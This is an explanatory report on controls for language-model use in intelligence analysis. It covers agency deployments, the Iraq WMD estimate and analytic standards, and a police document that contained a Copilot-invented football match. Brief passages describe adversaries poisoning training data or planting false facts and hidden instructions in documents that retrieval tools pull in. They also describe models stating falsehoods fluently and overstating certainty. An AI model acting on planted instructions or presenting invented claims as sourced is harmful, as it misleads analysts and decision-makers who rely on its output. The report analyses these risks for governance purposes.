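# Governing AI in intelligence analysis: source records, human challenge and limits on high-stakes use

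## Intelligence analysis and what language models change in it

Intelligence analysts judge what collected information means and what is likely to happen, on behalf of people who must make decisions. They produce analytic products, which are written assessments or briefings for ministers, officials or commanders. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article on the CIA's website. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or watch an enemy's missile sites, so they rely on a service that can get closer to observe for them and do much of the interpretation.

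Intelligence agencies have begun to use large language models (LLMs) in analysis. An LLM is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. It can search, translate, summarise and draft far faster than a person. It can also state a falsehood as fluently as a truth, and an assessment that contains a false statement may inform a decision as grave as going to war. Officials and scholars have proposed recording where each claim came from, logging what the software did, requiring people to dispute assessments, warning readers, and limiting AI in decisions to use force. How well any of these controls could work depends a good deal on where in the process a model is used.

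### How an analytic product is made

Intelligence work is usually described as a cycle. The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next* lists the stages as requirements, collection, analysis, reporting, consumption and feedback, which produces new requirements. It also raises the possibility that AI will collapse the sequence altogether.

A collector, such as a case officer or an intercept station, typically files a raw report with a description of how the source came to know the information and how reliable the source has been before. An analyst responsible for a country or subject searches the incoming reports together with news, imagery and older assessments, and calls on linguists for foreign material. The analyst then looks for patterns, forms hypotheses, weighs rival readings of the same evidence and decides how much confidence each deserves. *The Quiet Cognitive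 Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) calls this stage sensemaking. Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, stresses that analysts do much of it together, by asking questions and arguing.

The analyst writes a draft, which commonly opens with key judgements, the few conclusions a busy reader will remember. Colleagues comment on it and supervisors review it. American drafts must also meet Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for matters such as sourcing and expressing uncertainty. The directive was written when databases were already routine but chatbots were not, and McMahon (2024) suggests that it may be time to re-examine it. After review, the agency sends the product to its readers, whose questions start the next round.

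Analysts can now use a model at nearly all of these steps. In search, it picks out the few relevant reports from a large collection. In translation, The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes a National Security Agency programme that automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts need read only a fraction of millions of intercepts. (Some of that software is probably older than LLMs.) A tool that has found two hundred documents can also summarise them. Hypothesis generation is a larger change, because an analyst who asks a model for possible explanations of a troop movement receives a list and may never write their own. In drafting, the last step, the model's wording can reach the reader.

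A reviewer reading a draft has a chance to catch its errors, but an error in search or translation limits what the analyst sees, and the analyst may never learn of it.

### What agencies have disclosed

Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that in 2019 a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to write evidence summaries for Sable Spear, an American operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human-only analysis and 400 per cent more people. Bajak gives no figure for how many of these leads proved sound.

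By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool the CIA built. Osiris works on open-source material, meaning public or commercially available information. It writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot that analysts can ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that Osiris ran on several companies' models but would not name them. He also declined to say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

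Language models have since come into use on classified as well as open work. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* quotes Major General Robert Kinney, chief AI officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), on ChatDIA. It is the first chatbot to run on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communication System, the American top-secret network. The DIA deployed it on a small scale in the autumn of 2025 and widened access in December. Kinney next wants to use agents, software that carries out a chain of tasks semi-autonomously, "in the classified fabric".

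The CIA has said the most about where this is heading. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but it would help them draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Cointelegraph's *CIA to integrate AI 'co-workers' to process intelligence, catch spies* reports that he expected this "within the next couple of years". Ellis also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

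His assurance about thinking is hard to reconcile with his list of tasks. Key judgements are the conclusions of the piece, and whoever drafts them first decides what the others will argue about. Under the plan to compare drafts with standards, a fault in a model can pass through both stages if the same model drafts the text and checks it. Defense One's account of the AI-generated report does not give the report's subject or describe any human review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a routine digest or something more consequential.

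The CIA clearly wants to adopt AI quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Australian agencies have disclosed less. The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence, says it uses AI to triage large volumes of data.

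### The informational risks

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no source behind it. For example, a model asked to summarise twelve reports on a naval base might add a submarine's departure that none of them mentions, in a sentence that looks like the rest of the summary. Mulchandani advised colleagues to treat a generative model as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of both insight and falsehood. That is sensible advice for brainstorming, but an analyst who wants to cite the model's output still has a lot of checking to do.

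Lost source context is a subtler problem, because every sentence in a summary may be accurate. A summary can repeat the story in a raw report but omit the warning that its only source heard it second-hand and has a motive to exaggerate. Translation does similar damage. Sabine Mokry compared the Chinese and English versions of 91 foreign policy statements and found that in 70 per cent of the substantive differences, the Chinese text signalled more "illegitimate ambitions", according to the Lowy Institute's *Lost in translation*. A faithful summary of the English versions would therefore make Beijing's position look milder than it does in the originals. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) develops a theory in which the justification for a belief is spread across a group of people. On such a view, a minister may rely on a claim because somebody further up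 the chain can defend it, and a summary stripped of its sources breaks that chain. Mulchandani made the same demand in practical terms, saying that analysts must be able to "mark out with absolute certainty where the information comes from".

An adversary can also corrupt a language model's inputs. It can poison the training data before the agency receives the model, or plant false facts or hidden instructions in documents that the software retrieves when an analyst asks a question. For instance, a hostile service might post invented shipping notices on a trade forum that it expects open-source tools to scrape. If a dozen sites copy the notices, a summary may report them as widely confirmed. Analysts call this circular reporting, where one source reappears through several channels and is counted as several sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies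 in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, judges even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. Deception is not new in intelligence work. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and slipping in pieces from another box. Language models increase the amount of material that can pass into a summary without anyone having looked at it.

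A language model's draft can sound more certain than its source. If a source writes that a general "may have" ordered an exercise, the model can easily write that he did. Pfaff warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The risk is unusually high for readers of intelligence, who depend on small differences between "likely" and "almost certain" and seldom see the underlying evidence.

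Convergence on the common view arises because a model tends to reproduce the most frequent interpretation in its training text. If twenty analysts in different agencies ask the same model why a government has closed its airspace, they may all get versions of the same answer, and their later agreement will look like corroboration. Pfaff contrasts this with the profession's standards, which value dissent and devil's advocacy. Her note argues from theories of cognition and reports no test on analysts, so the size of the effect and whether newer models make it better or worse remain open questions.

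Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Erskine adds in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* that, over time, people who defer to such outputs become less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. The typical case is a duty analyst at three in the morning with a brief due at five, who reads the generated summary, finds it plausible and sends it on. Automation bias makes all the other risks more serious, because each of them depends on a person failing to catch something. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, doubted that any president would accept "I don't know, the black box just told me so", but a president would learn that the analyst had relied on the machine only if the analyst admitted it.

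### Logan's two scarcities

Sarah Logan, an international relations scholar at the Australian National University (ANU), argues that the problem goes beyond individual bad outputs. She worked in intelligence analysis for the Australian government before becoming an academic, according to ANU's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*. Her 2024 article on the subject is part of an ANU project, led by Toni Erskine, on AI and the resort to force, meaning a state's decision to start a war or other armed attack.

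She starts from the claim that analysis inherently suffers from two shortages. Information scarcity is, roughly, a lack of information, and epistemic scarcity is a lack of good grounds for turning information into knowledge. In ANU's *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), the notice for a seminar on the article, she says that LLMs compound both and traces the risk to the rise of private actors in data markets and to changes in the intelligence environment after the September 11 attacks.

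The argument about information is that commercial firms dominate the collection of data for building LLMs and have few commercial incentives to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency therefore cannot easily acquire the data to build its own model. If it buys a model from a vendor instead, it cannot easily check whether the data behind it are credible or whether an outsider has tampered with them. The agency would then depend on a source it cannot easily test, even though testing sources is central to its work.

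Logan's argument about knowledge assumes that the agency has all the data it could want. But much of that data would come only from online sources, so English-language text would dominate it. Logan concludes that a model built on it has a limited ability to deliver truthful judgements that could inform a decision to go to war in an ethical and accountable way. Much of what matters in a crisis never appears online, and what does appear may be in Farsi or Korean.

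She ends by arguing that authoritarian governments can harvest online data with greater legal compliance from private firms, which leaves Western states such as Australia at an operational disadvantage. Her remedies are mainly procurement guidelines and oversight of the tools agencies buy.

### How the argument stands in 2026

The claim about incentives has held up least well, at least for the United States, where leading firms clearly want this business. In December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Military Times reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that ChatGPT joined the platform in August 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic built a version of its model, Claude Gov, for classified material, according to NextGen Defense.

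Agencies do not want the models on just any terms, however. Early in 2026 Anthropic declined to lift restrictions that barred the use of its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated its products a "supply chain risk", President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, and the company went to court. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and would buy from several vendors. The episode qualifies Logan's point more than it refutes it. Agencies can get models, but from firms with their own policies, and a change of policy on either side can leave analysts without a tool.

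Her point about inspection still mostly holds. Buying access to a model does not by itself give an agency access to the training data, and none of the announcements about these deployments mentions a right to examine it. Using several vendors protects an agency against losing one of them, but leaves it with several opaque sets of training data instead of one. Even if an agency found a problem in the data, it could not easily fix the model. John Beieler, then the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could remove a single item from a trained model with a robust guarantee that it was gone. He was talking about Americans' personal data, but the difficulty would be the same with a poisoned document.

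Retrieval is the best answer to Logan's case, but it addresses only about half of it. In a retrieval system, the software searches a store of documents that the agency controls and passes relevant extracts to the model with the analyst's question. The model then writes its reply from those extracts. The store can hold material the vendor never had, such as classified reports, intercepts in Korean and last night's cables. This considerably reduces information scarcity. The system can also attach a reference to each statement so that an analyst can check it against the document. But the model's training text still shapes which extracts it treats as important, which explanation it puts first and how firmly it phrases that explanation. Retrieval also creates a route for planted text to reach the model.

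Machine translation across 90 languages means that analysts are no longer confined to material in English. But Logan's claim was about the text a model learns from, and the brief in which she summarises her article does not say how much of that text is in English. Her evidence therefore cannot show how much newer models have changed in this respect. Mokry's finding suggests that fluent translation would not be enough anyway. A system can translate a Chinese sentence perfectly and still miss that Beijing published something softer in English, unless somebody asks it to compare the two.

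Dover would reject Logan's premise that data is scarce. In Dover's account, information science once made meaning from scarce data but now deals with abundance, and the analyst's job is shifting towards spotting the machine's mistakes. The two views conflict less than they seem to. There is far more text than anyone can read, but very little of it reveals what a foreign leader intends to do next week. Mulchandani called the resulting task finding "the needle in the needle stack". Dover is right about volume, but Logan's description seems better for a decision on war, where the decisive facts are those an adversary hides.

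The comparison with authoritarian states is the hardest part to assess. It depends on a legal difference that still exists. But Osiris already draws on commercially available data, and American agencies now rent some of the strongest models in the world, so it is doubtful that the United States is at a "disadvantage". The word may fit Australia better, since it has to reach the same firms and data markets partly through its alliances.

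### The controls and what to ask of them

Pfaff writes that current policy provides no answer on how to validate a machine-sourced judgement or audit AI's influence on one. Her recommendations, which overlap with most of what others have proposed, include distinguishing AI contributions from human ones, recording prompts, keeping audit logs and protecting formal dissent. Source records, or provenance, let a reader trace a claim to its origin. An audit log stores prompts, model versions, retrieved documents, outputs and human edits in a tamper-resistant form. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit. A challenge function gives a person or unit the standing duty to dispute an assessment. Warnings alert readers that AI contributed to the product. The most restrictive proposals would keep AI out of some decisions about whether to resort to force,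 or confine it to a supporting role.

It helps to ask the same practical questions about each of these, because they all sound reasonable in the abstract. One is how much software and, above all, how much of analysts' time it requires, since time spent documenting one judgement is not available for the next. Another is how much delay it adds. A two-day review may suit an annual estimate but be useless during a missile attack.

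A good record of analysts' sources and searches is also a good target for intruders. In November 2026 news broke of an intrusion into an unclassified system that analysts at the CIA and ODNI used for open-source research. The material was not secret, but experts warned that the analysts' searches could show which governments and military developments interested Washington, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). A full audit log would hold the same kind of information in greater detail.

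Rules also differ in how easily compliance can be checked. An inspector can count missing citations, but can't tell from a signature whether an analyst kept human judgement at the centre, because it looks the same whether the analyst accepted a draft after thirty seconds or spent all afternoon challenging it. Even a rule that can be checked needs somebody to enforce it. That might be the agency's own managers, who also want the product out on time, or an outside body such as Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The Inspector-General has reported on agencies' use of AI and found that many were setting up governance boards. Logan cites that report with approval but wanted the agencies to talk more about whether the tools are accurate.

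## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and the rules it produced

The main American rules on how analysts source and express their judgements followed a mistaken estimate. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile plants and no substantial stockpiles.

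In February 2004 President Bush set up a commission led by former senator Charles Robb and appeals court judge Laurence Silberman. They told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) reconstructs how that happened. Its British counterpart is the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review after its chairman.

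### Curveball

Nearly all the American information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. Germany's intelligence service controlled him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. German officers questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the DIA that handled human sources. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not speak to them.

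Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense HUMINT Service circulated almost 100 of his reports but never tried to find out whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. But while analysts could see that his story was consistent and technically plausible, they could not establish from their desks whether he had been where he said he had.

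The agencies' wording became more certain over time. In December 2000 they attributed the claim to a single source and said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents, and in September 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile plants. The NIE stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said that it could have them. The evidence had grown much less than the certainty, since only three other people had reported on mobile plants, once each.

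Doubts about Curveball had meanwhile been growing inside the CIA. An American officer met him in May 2000 to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent, and found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

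The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew of these warnings. Analysts at other agencies did not see the messages about his handling, and readers of the NIE learned only that he was a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would take "credible" to mean that he was reliable.

The strongest warning came around the time the NIE went to press. A CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the claim.

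Accounts differ on whether CIA leaders were warned about Curveball. The division chief said that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, and that he mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said that they had not discussed Curveball. The Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became milder when it was put in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed any of this criticism to Powell, who was then trying to remove weak material from his speech.

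Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

### What readers could not see

The NIE attributed its claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but a reader could not tell that one man had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each.

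One of those others, who had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, was already a known fabricator. The Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice in May 2002 that he had made up his information, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically. Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. By July they were using the report again, and it reached both the NIE and Powell's speech. A defence official who knew of the notice attended the meetings on the speech without realising that some of the material came from him.

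Some of the corroboration was also weaker than it looked. A December 2002 CIA memorandum gave as one reason to believe Curveball that American contractors had built a working copy of his design. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later concluded that only drawings existed. The biological reporting also affected other parts of the estimate. One CIA analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones.

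British intelligence also received reports on mobile laboratories through a foreign service. The Committee of Privy Counsellors does not name the source, but the description fits Curveball. The committee found that the reports reaching Britain had an important technical detail wrong. Correct reports would have described laboratories that made a wet slurry, which keeps for less time than dried agent and was unsuitable for stockpiling. The main ground for judging that Iraq held recently made stocks was therefore an error in relaying the source's account, whether or not the account was true.

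An LLM could repeat these failures without hallucinating. If it summarised the roughly one hundred reports on mobile plants as "extensive reporting from several sources", the phrase would be accurate but about as misleading as the one in the NIE.

### Objections that changed nothing

The agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, analysts erred by turning a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption, so that they in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They took Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as a sign of uranium enrichment, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors. Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. A CIA memorandum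 treated years of fruitless searches for mobile plants as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". The commission found no indication that the analysts had considered the simpler explanation that the plants did not exist.

Most agencies, but not all, agreed with the nuclear judgement. The CIA also held a meeting about Curveball on 19 December 2002. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that the supporting evidence showed only that he had visited certain places, and that his reporting had tailed off once he had secured the right to stay in his new country. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Both women later described the exchange as fairly heated.

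A qualified person had therefore raised the right objection about three months before the war. It failed largely because the official who had called the meeting regarded the weapons analyst as the master of the case and looked to her for answers. The next day he wrote in a draft summary that an "exhaustive review" had found Curveball credible. He acknowledged "legitimate questions" about Curveball, but only after presenting the case for him.

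Secrecy blocked a similar objection in London. Brian Jones, an expert in the Defence Intelligence Staff, thought the language about chemical agents in a government dossier was too certain. His superiors relied on a new report that neither he nor his staff could see. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that Jones had been right to raise his concerns and that the experts should have seen the report.

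### From assessment to advocacy

The dossier appeared in September 2002 under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces assessments for the British government as a whole. The JIC had never published anything before. The dossier did not clearly convey the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence it had, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors called this a serious weakness. The Privy Counsellors also found that, because the dossier carried the JIC's name and authority, "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear".

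The best-known example is the claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The underlying report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving munitions into place. JIC staff took this to refer to battlefield munitions being moved from forward stores to military units, a timing soldiers would have found unsurprising. They left that interpretation out of both the classified assessment and the dossier, and some newspapers took the claim to refer to ballistic missiles.

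It is much harder to say whether a better assessment would have prevented the war. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the British government's move towards stronger action in spring 2002 was not based on new intelligence about Iraq. Neither policymakers nor the agencies re-evaluated their evidence in early 2003, while inspectors kept reporting generally negative results. The American commissioners found no sign that political pressure had altered analysts' judgements. Better sourcing would have weakened the public case, but ministers and presidents might still have made the same decision.

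### The 2004 Act and the directives

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. Robb and Silberman had not yet reported, so the Act must have drawn more on earlier inquiries, including one by the Senate intelligence committee. The Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required the director to make a person or office responsible for analytic integrity, which includes ensuring that finished products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. It also required the director to set up a process for alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis", of intelligence products. Agencies have to do this analysis only "as appropriate", which leaves them a good deal of choice about when to do it.

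The director's office, ODNI, turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, first issued in 2007. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended in December 2022 and June 2023. The amendments strengthened the role of the ombuds, an official who handles analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation, and required annual training in the standards, but added no reference to AI.

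Several of the directive's nine tradecraft standards seem to respond to problems in the Iraq estimate. Products should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including a source's access, motivation and validation and the possibility of deception. A companion directive, ICD 206, gives the details on sourcing, and a later American standard covers how to cite AI output. ICD 206 describes source summary statements, which assess the whole body of sources and identify the ones that matter most to the key judgements. From a frank statement of this kind in 2002, readers would have learned that the claim about mobile plants depended almost entirely on a man whom the CIA could not question. ODNI "strongly encourages" these statements but does not require them.

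Analysts must also choose their words of probability from a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst may think an event likely but have low confidence in that view because the evidence is thin. Products must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The NIE expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons but gave no separate figure for how probable this was.

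### The standards applied to a machine's draft

Suppose that a language model writes the following paragraph about an invented country:

> Norland will likely move coastal missiles to Port Asker within two weeks. A port worker with direct access, a regional newspaper and commercial satellite imagery all indicate that crews have prepared launch sites there. We assume that the newspaper did not get its story from the port worker. The activity could be part of an exercise, but this is less likely because Norland has not announced one. This judgement is new; we saw no preparations in February.

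| Tradecraft standard | What the paragraph contains | What would settle whether it meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources | A brief label for each source | The collector's checks on the port worker |
| 2. Explain uncertainty | "Likely", but nothing about confidence | Software can check the term; an analyst has to stand behind the odds |
| 3. Separate information, assumptions and judgements | One labelled assumption | A reader can check the label, but not whether the assumption is true |
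| 4. Analyse alternatives | An exercise, and a reason to doubt it | A record of how anyone weighed it |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | Nothing | Somebody who knows what the readers must decide |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The main point first, with reasons | A careful reader, who also needs any contrary reports |
| 7. Explain changes in judgement | A comparison with February | The February product |
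| 8. Be accurate | A prediction with a deadline | Events |
| 9. Use visual material where appropriate | Nothing, though a map would help | An editor |

A model can do much of this. It can put the main point first, use the right term, label assumptions, offer an alternative and compare the draft with an earlier product if it has access to one. It could also add the missing map and a sentence on implications if an editor asked for them.

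Only a person can vouch for the port worker. The phrase "with direct access" serves the same purpose here as "deemed credible" did in 2002, and it is only as reliable as the checks that somebody carried out. Someone must also take responsibility for the judgement. Under the accuracy standard, readers should receive the message that the analyst intended to send. An analyst who approves the draft without forming a view has no intended message to compare it with.

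The most serious faults may not be visible in the text. If the newspaper interviewed the port worker, the three sources are two. The model may have retrieved but left out a fourth report that said the crews were repairing a road. Nobody can tell from the sentence about an exercise whether anyone considered that possibility or the model supplied it because the prompt asked for an alternative. The reason given there is poor, since governments do not announce every exercise, but a busy reviewer could easily accept it.

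### McMahon's proposed amendment

Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, used a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center to examine what a generative tool would have to do to meet the standards on separating information from judgement and on alternatives. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) says the tool would need to cite its sources so that an analyst could recreate the findings, mark which words came directly from those sources, and keep facts apart from interpretation. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those facts. It may add that they suggest counter-surveillance, but it should cite a basis for saying so.

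The tool should also revise its view if a later report shows that somebody else was driving. It must explain why any alternative it offers is weaker than the main explanation. McMahon thinks tools may well be able to do all this, but presents the list as criteria for an experiment and reports no results.

The paper's larger concern is who owns the analysis. McMahon cites studies in which some office workers relied so heavily on AI that they let its output replace their own judgement. ICD 203 already calls for analysts to describe their methodologies, which could include disclosing their use of AI, but an analyst may not know that software sorted or selected the material before it reached them.

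McMahon therefore proposes adding a passage to the directive's standard on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would also have to follow the intelligence community's AI ethics framework and their own agency's rules. McMahon also proposes AI training for all staff, a standing working group on the standards, and an exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies will use a tool and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

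The amendment would make it harder for an analyst to blame the software. It is weaker as a control, because it does not require a record that would let a reviewer check whether the judgement was independent. A good analyst can also write a convincing explanation after reading the machine's answer. McMahon deliberately limits the wording to assessments and judgements and leaves out bulk data processing. That keeps the burden manageable, but Curveball's case went wrong well before anybody drafted a judgement, and a model that filters or translates reports can do damage at the same stage.

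### Evidence and enforcement

There is little evidence that these rules have made analysis more accurate. McMahon cites scholars who regard ICD 203 as an important step in making analysis a profession, and others who describe its benefits for different kinds of work. But McMahon also credits Welton Chang with distinguishing adherence to the standards from analytic performance. That distinction matters because a product can have impeccable source descriptions and a well-argued alternative and still be wrong.

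Agencies must review their own products against the standards. ODNI evaluates hundreds more, surveys analysts and interviews senior readers, and it reports to Congress. Reviews of this kind can show whether analysts follow the rules and whether readers are satisfied, but a reviewer who reads a forecast soon after publication usually cannot know whether it will come true. The probability scale would let ODNI go back later and check, for example, whether events that analysts called "likely" happened between 55 and 80 per cent of the time. The directive does not require anyone to do this. (Tests of structured analytic techniques, which come up later, offer more direct evidence on part of the question.)

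The better argument for the rules is that they make some faults visible. If analysts had applied the current sourcing standard to the NIE in good faith, a reader would probably have seen how much of it depended on Curveball. This benefit is modest, but it does not depend on the rules making analysts better forecasters.

Enforcement relies mainly on managers and reviewers. ODNI makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that their products apply the standards, but the directive sets no penalty for failing to do so. The ombuds can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the directive gives them no power to stop publication. Analysts outside ODNI must normally exhaust their own agency's procedures before going to the ombuds, unless they believe those procedures would not protect their confidentiality. Exhausting them could take too long in a crisis.

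The directive also contains little guidance on what should happen when a source is discredited after publication. Products must explain changes in their major judgements, but this does not help readers find older papers that relied on the same source. After the Iraq failure, the DIA changed its procedure and now reissues a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. But the Silberman-Robb Commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which reports a finished paper or briefing was based on, and ICD 203 does not require one.

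## An invented football match in a British police intelligence report

In 2025 and 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave Parliament two wrong explanations of how a false claim got into one of the force's intelligence documents. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and the police had recommended keeping Maccabi's supporters away. The police wrote in the document that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham United, in November 2023. No such match took place, and the claim was a hallucination from Microsoft Copilot, an ordinary office chatbot.

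The document went to Birmingham's safety advisory group (SAG), which the city council convenes to advise on safety at sports grounds. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary on the case in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published the findings of their own inquiry in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

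### How the match reached the document

In a large British police operation, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander is in charge of the tactical plan. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, eventually explained in a letter to the committee how the error had spread. According to Guildford (2026), the force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the results to the silver commander the same day. The match went into the silver plan, and the intelligence manager briefed the first gold meeting on it on 17 September. Nobody looked it up in the nearly seven weeks between the Copilot search and 23 October, and it was still in the document of that date, which the SAG considered the next day.

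The search began because an officer found nothing in the national system that football officers use, as Guildford described in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no record of any incidents. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, asked, "Is that not your answer?" The empty result suggested that earlier visits had passed without trouble, which was relevant to a risk assessment, but staff kept looking until they had a match to include.

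### Two denials and a correction

Guildford was the first to deny the use of AI, telling the committee on 1 December 2025 that the reference came from "social media scraping" and not from an AI search. On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI", and attributed the error to one person's Google search. Mike O'Hara, who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, also told MPs that nobody had used AI.

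Guildford had given Cooke's inspectors the same assurance, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of this on 9 January. He corrected his evidence in a letter dated 12 January, which became public on 14 January, the day the inspectorate published its findings. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) also reported the apology and the earlier denial.

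The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and staff had not initially told him or O'Hara about it. But people inside the force had disclosed it by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he testified a second time.

Guildford retired on 16 January. The local police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could have dismissed him but did not, and said Guildford had acted with honour. Three days later Foster referred him to the police watchdog, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. A headline in LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe* put his payout at £58,000.

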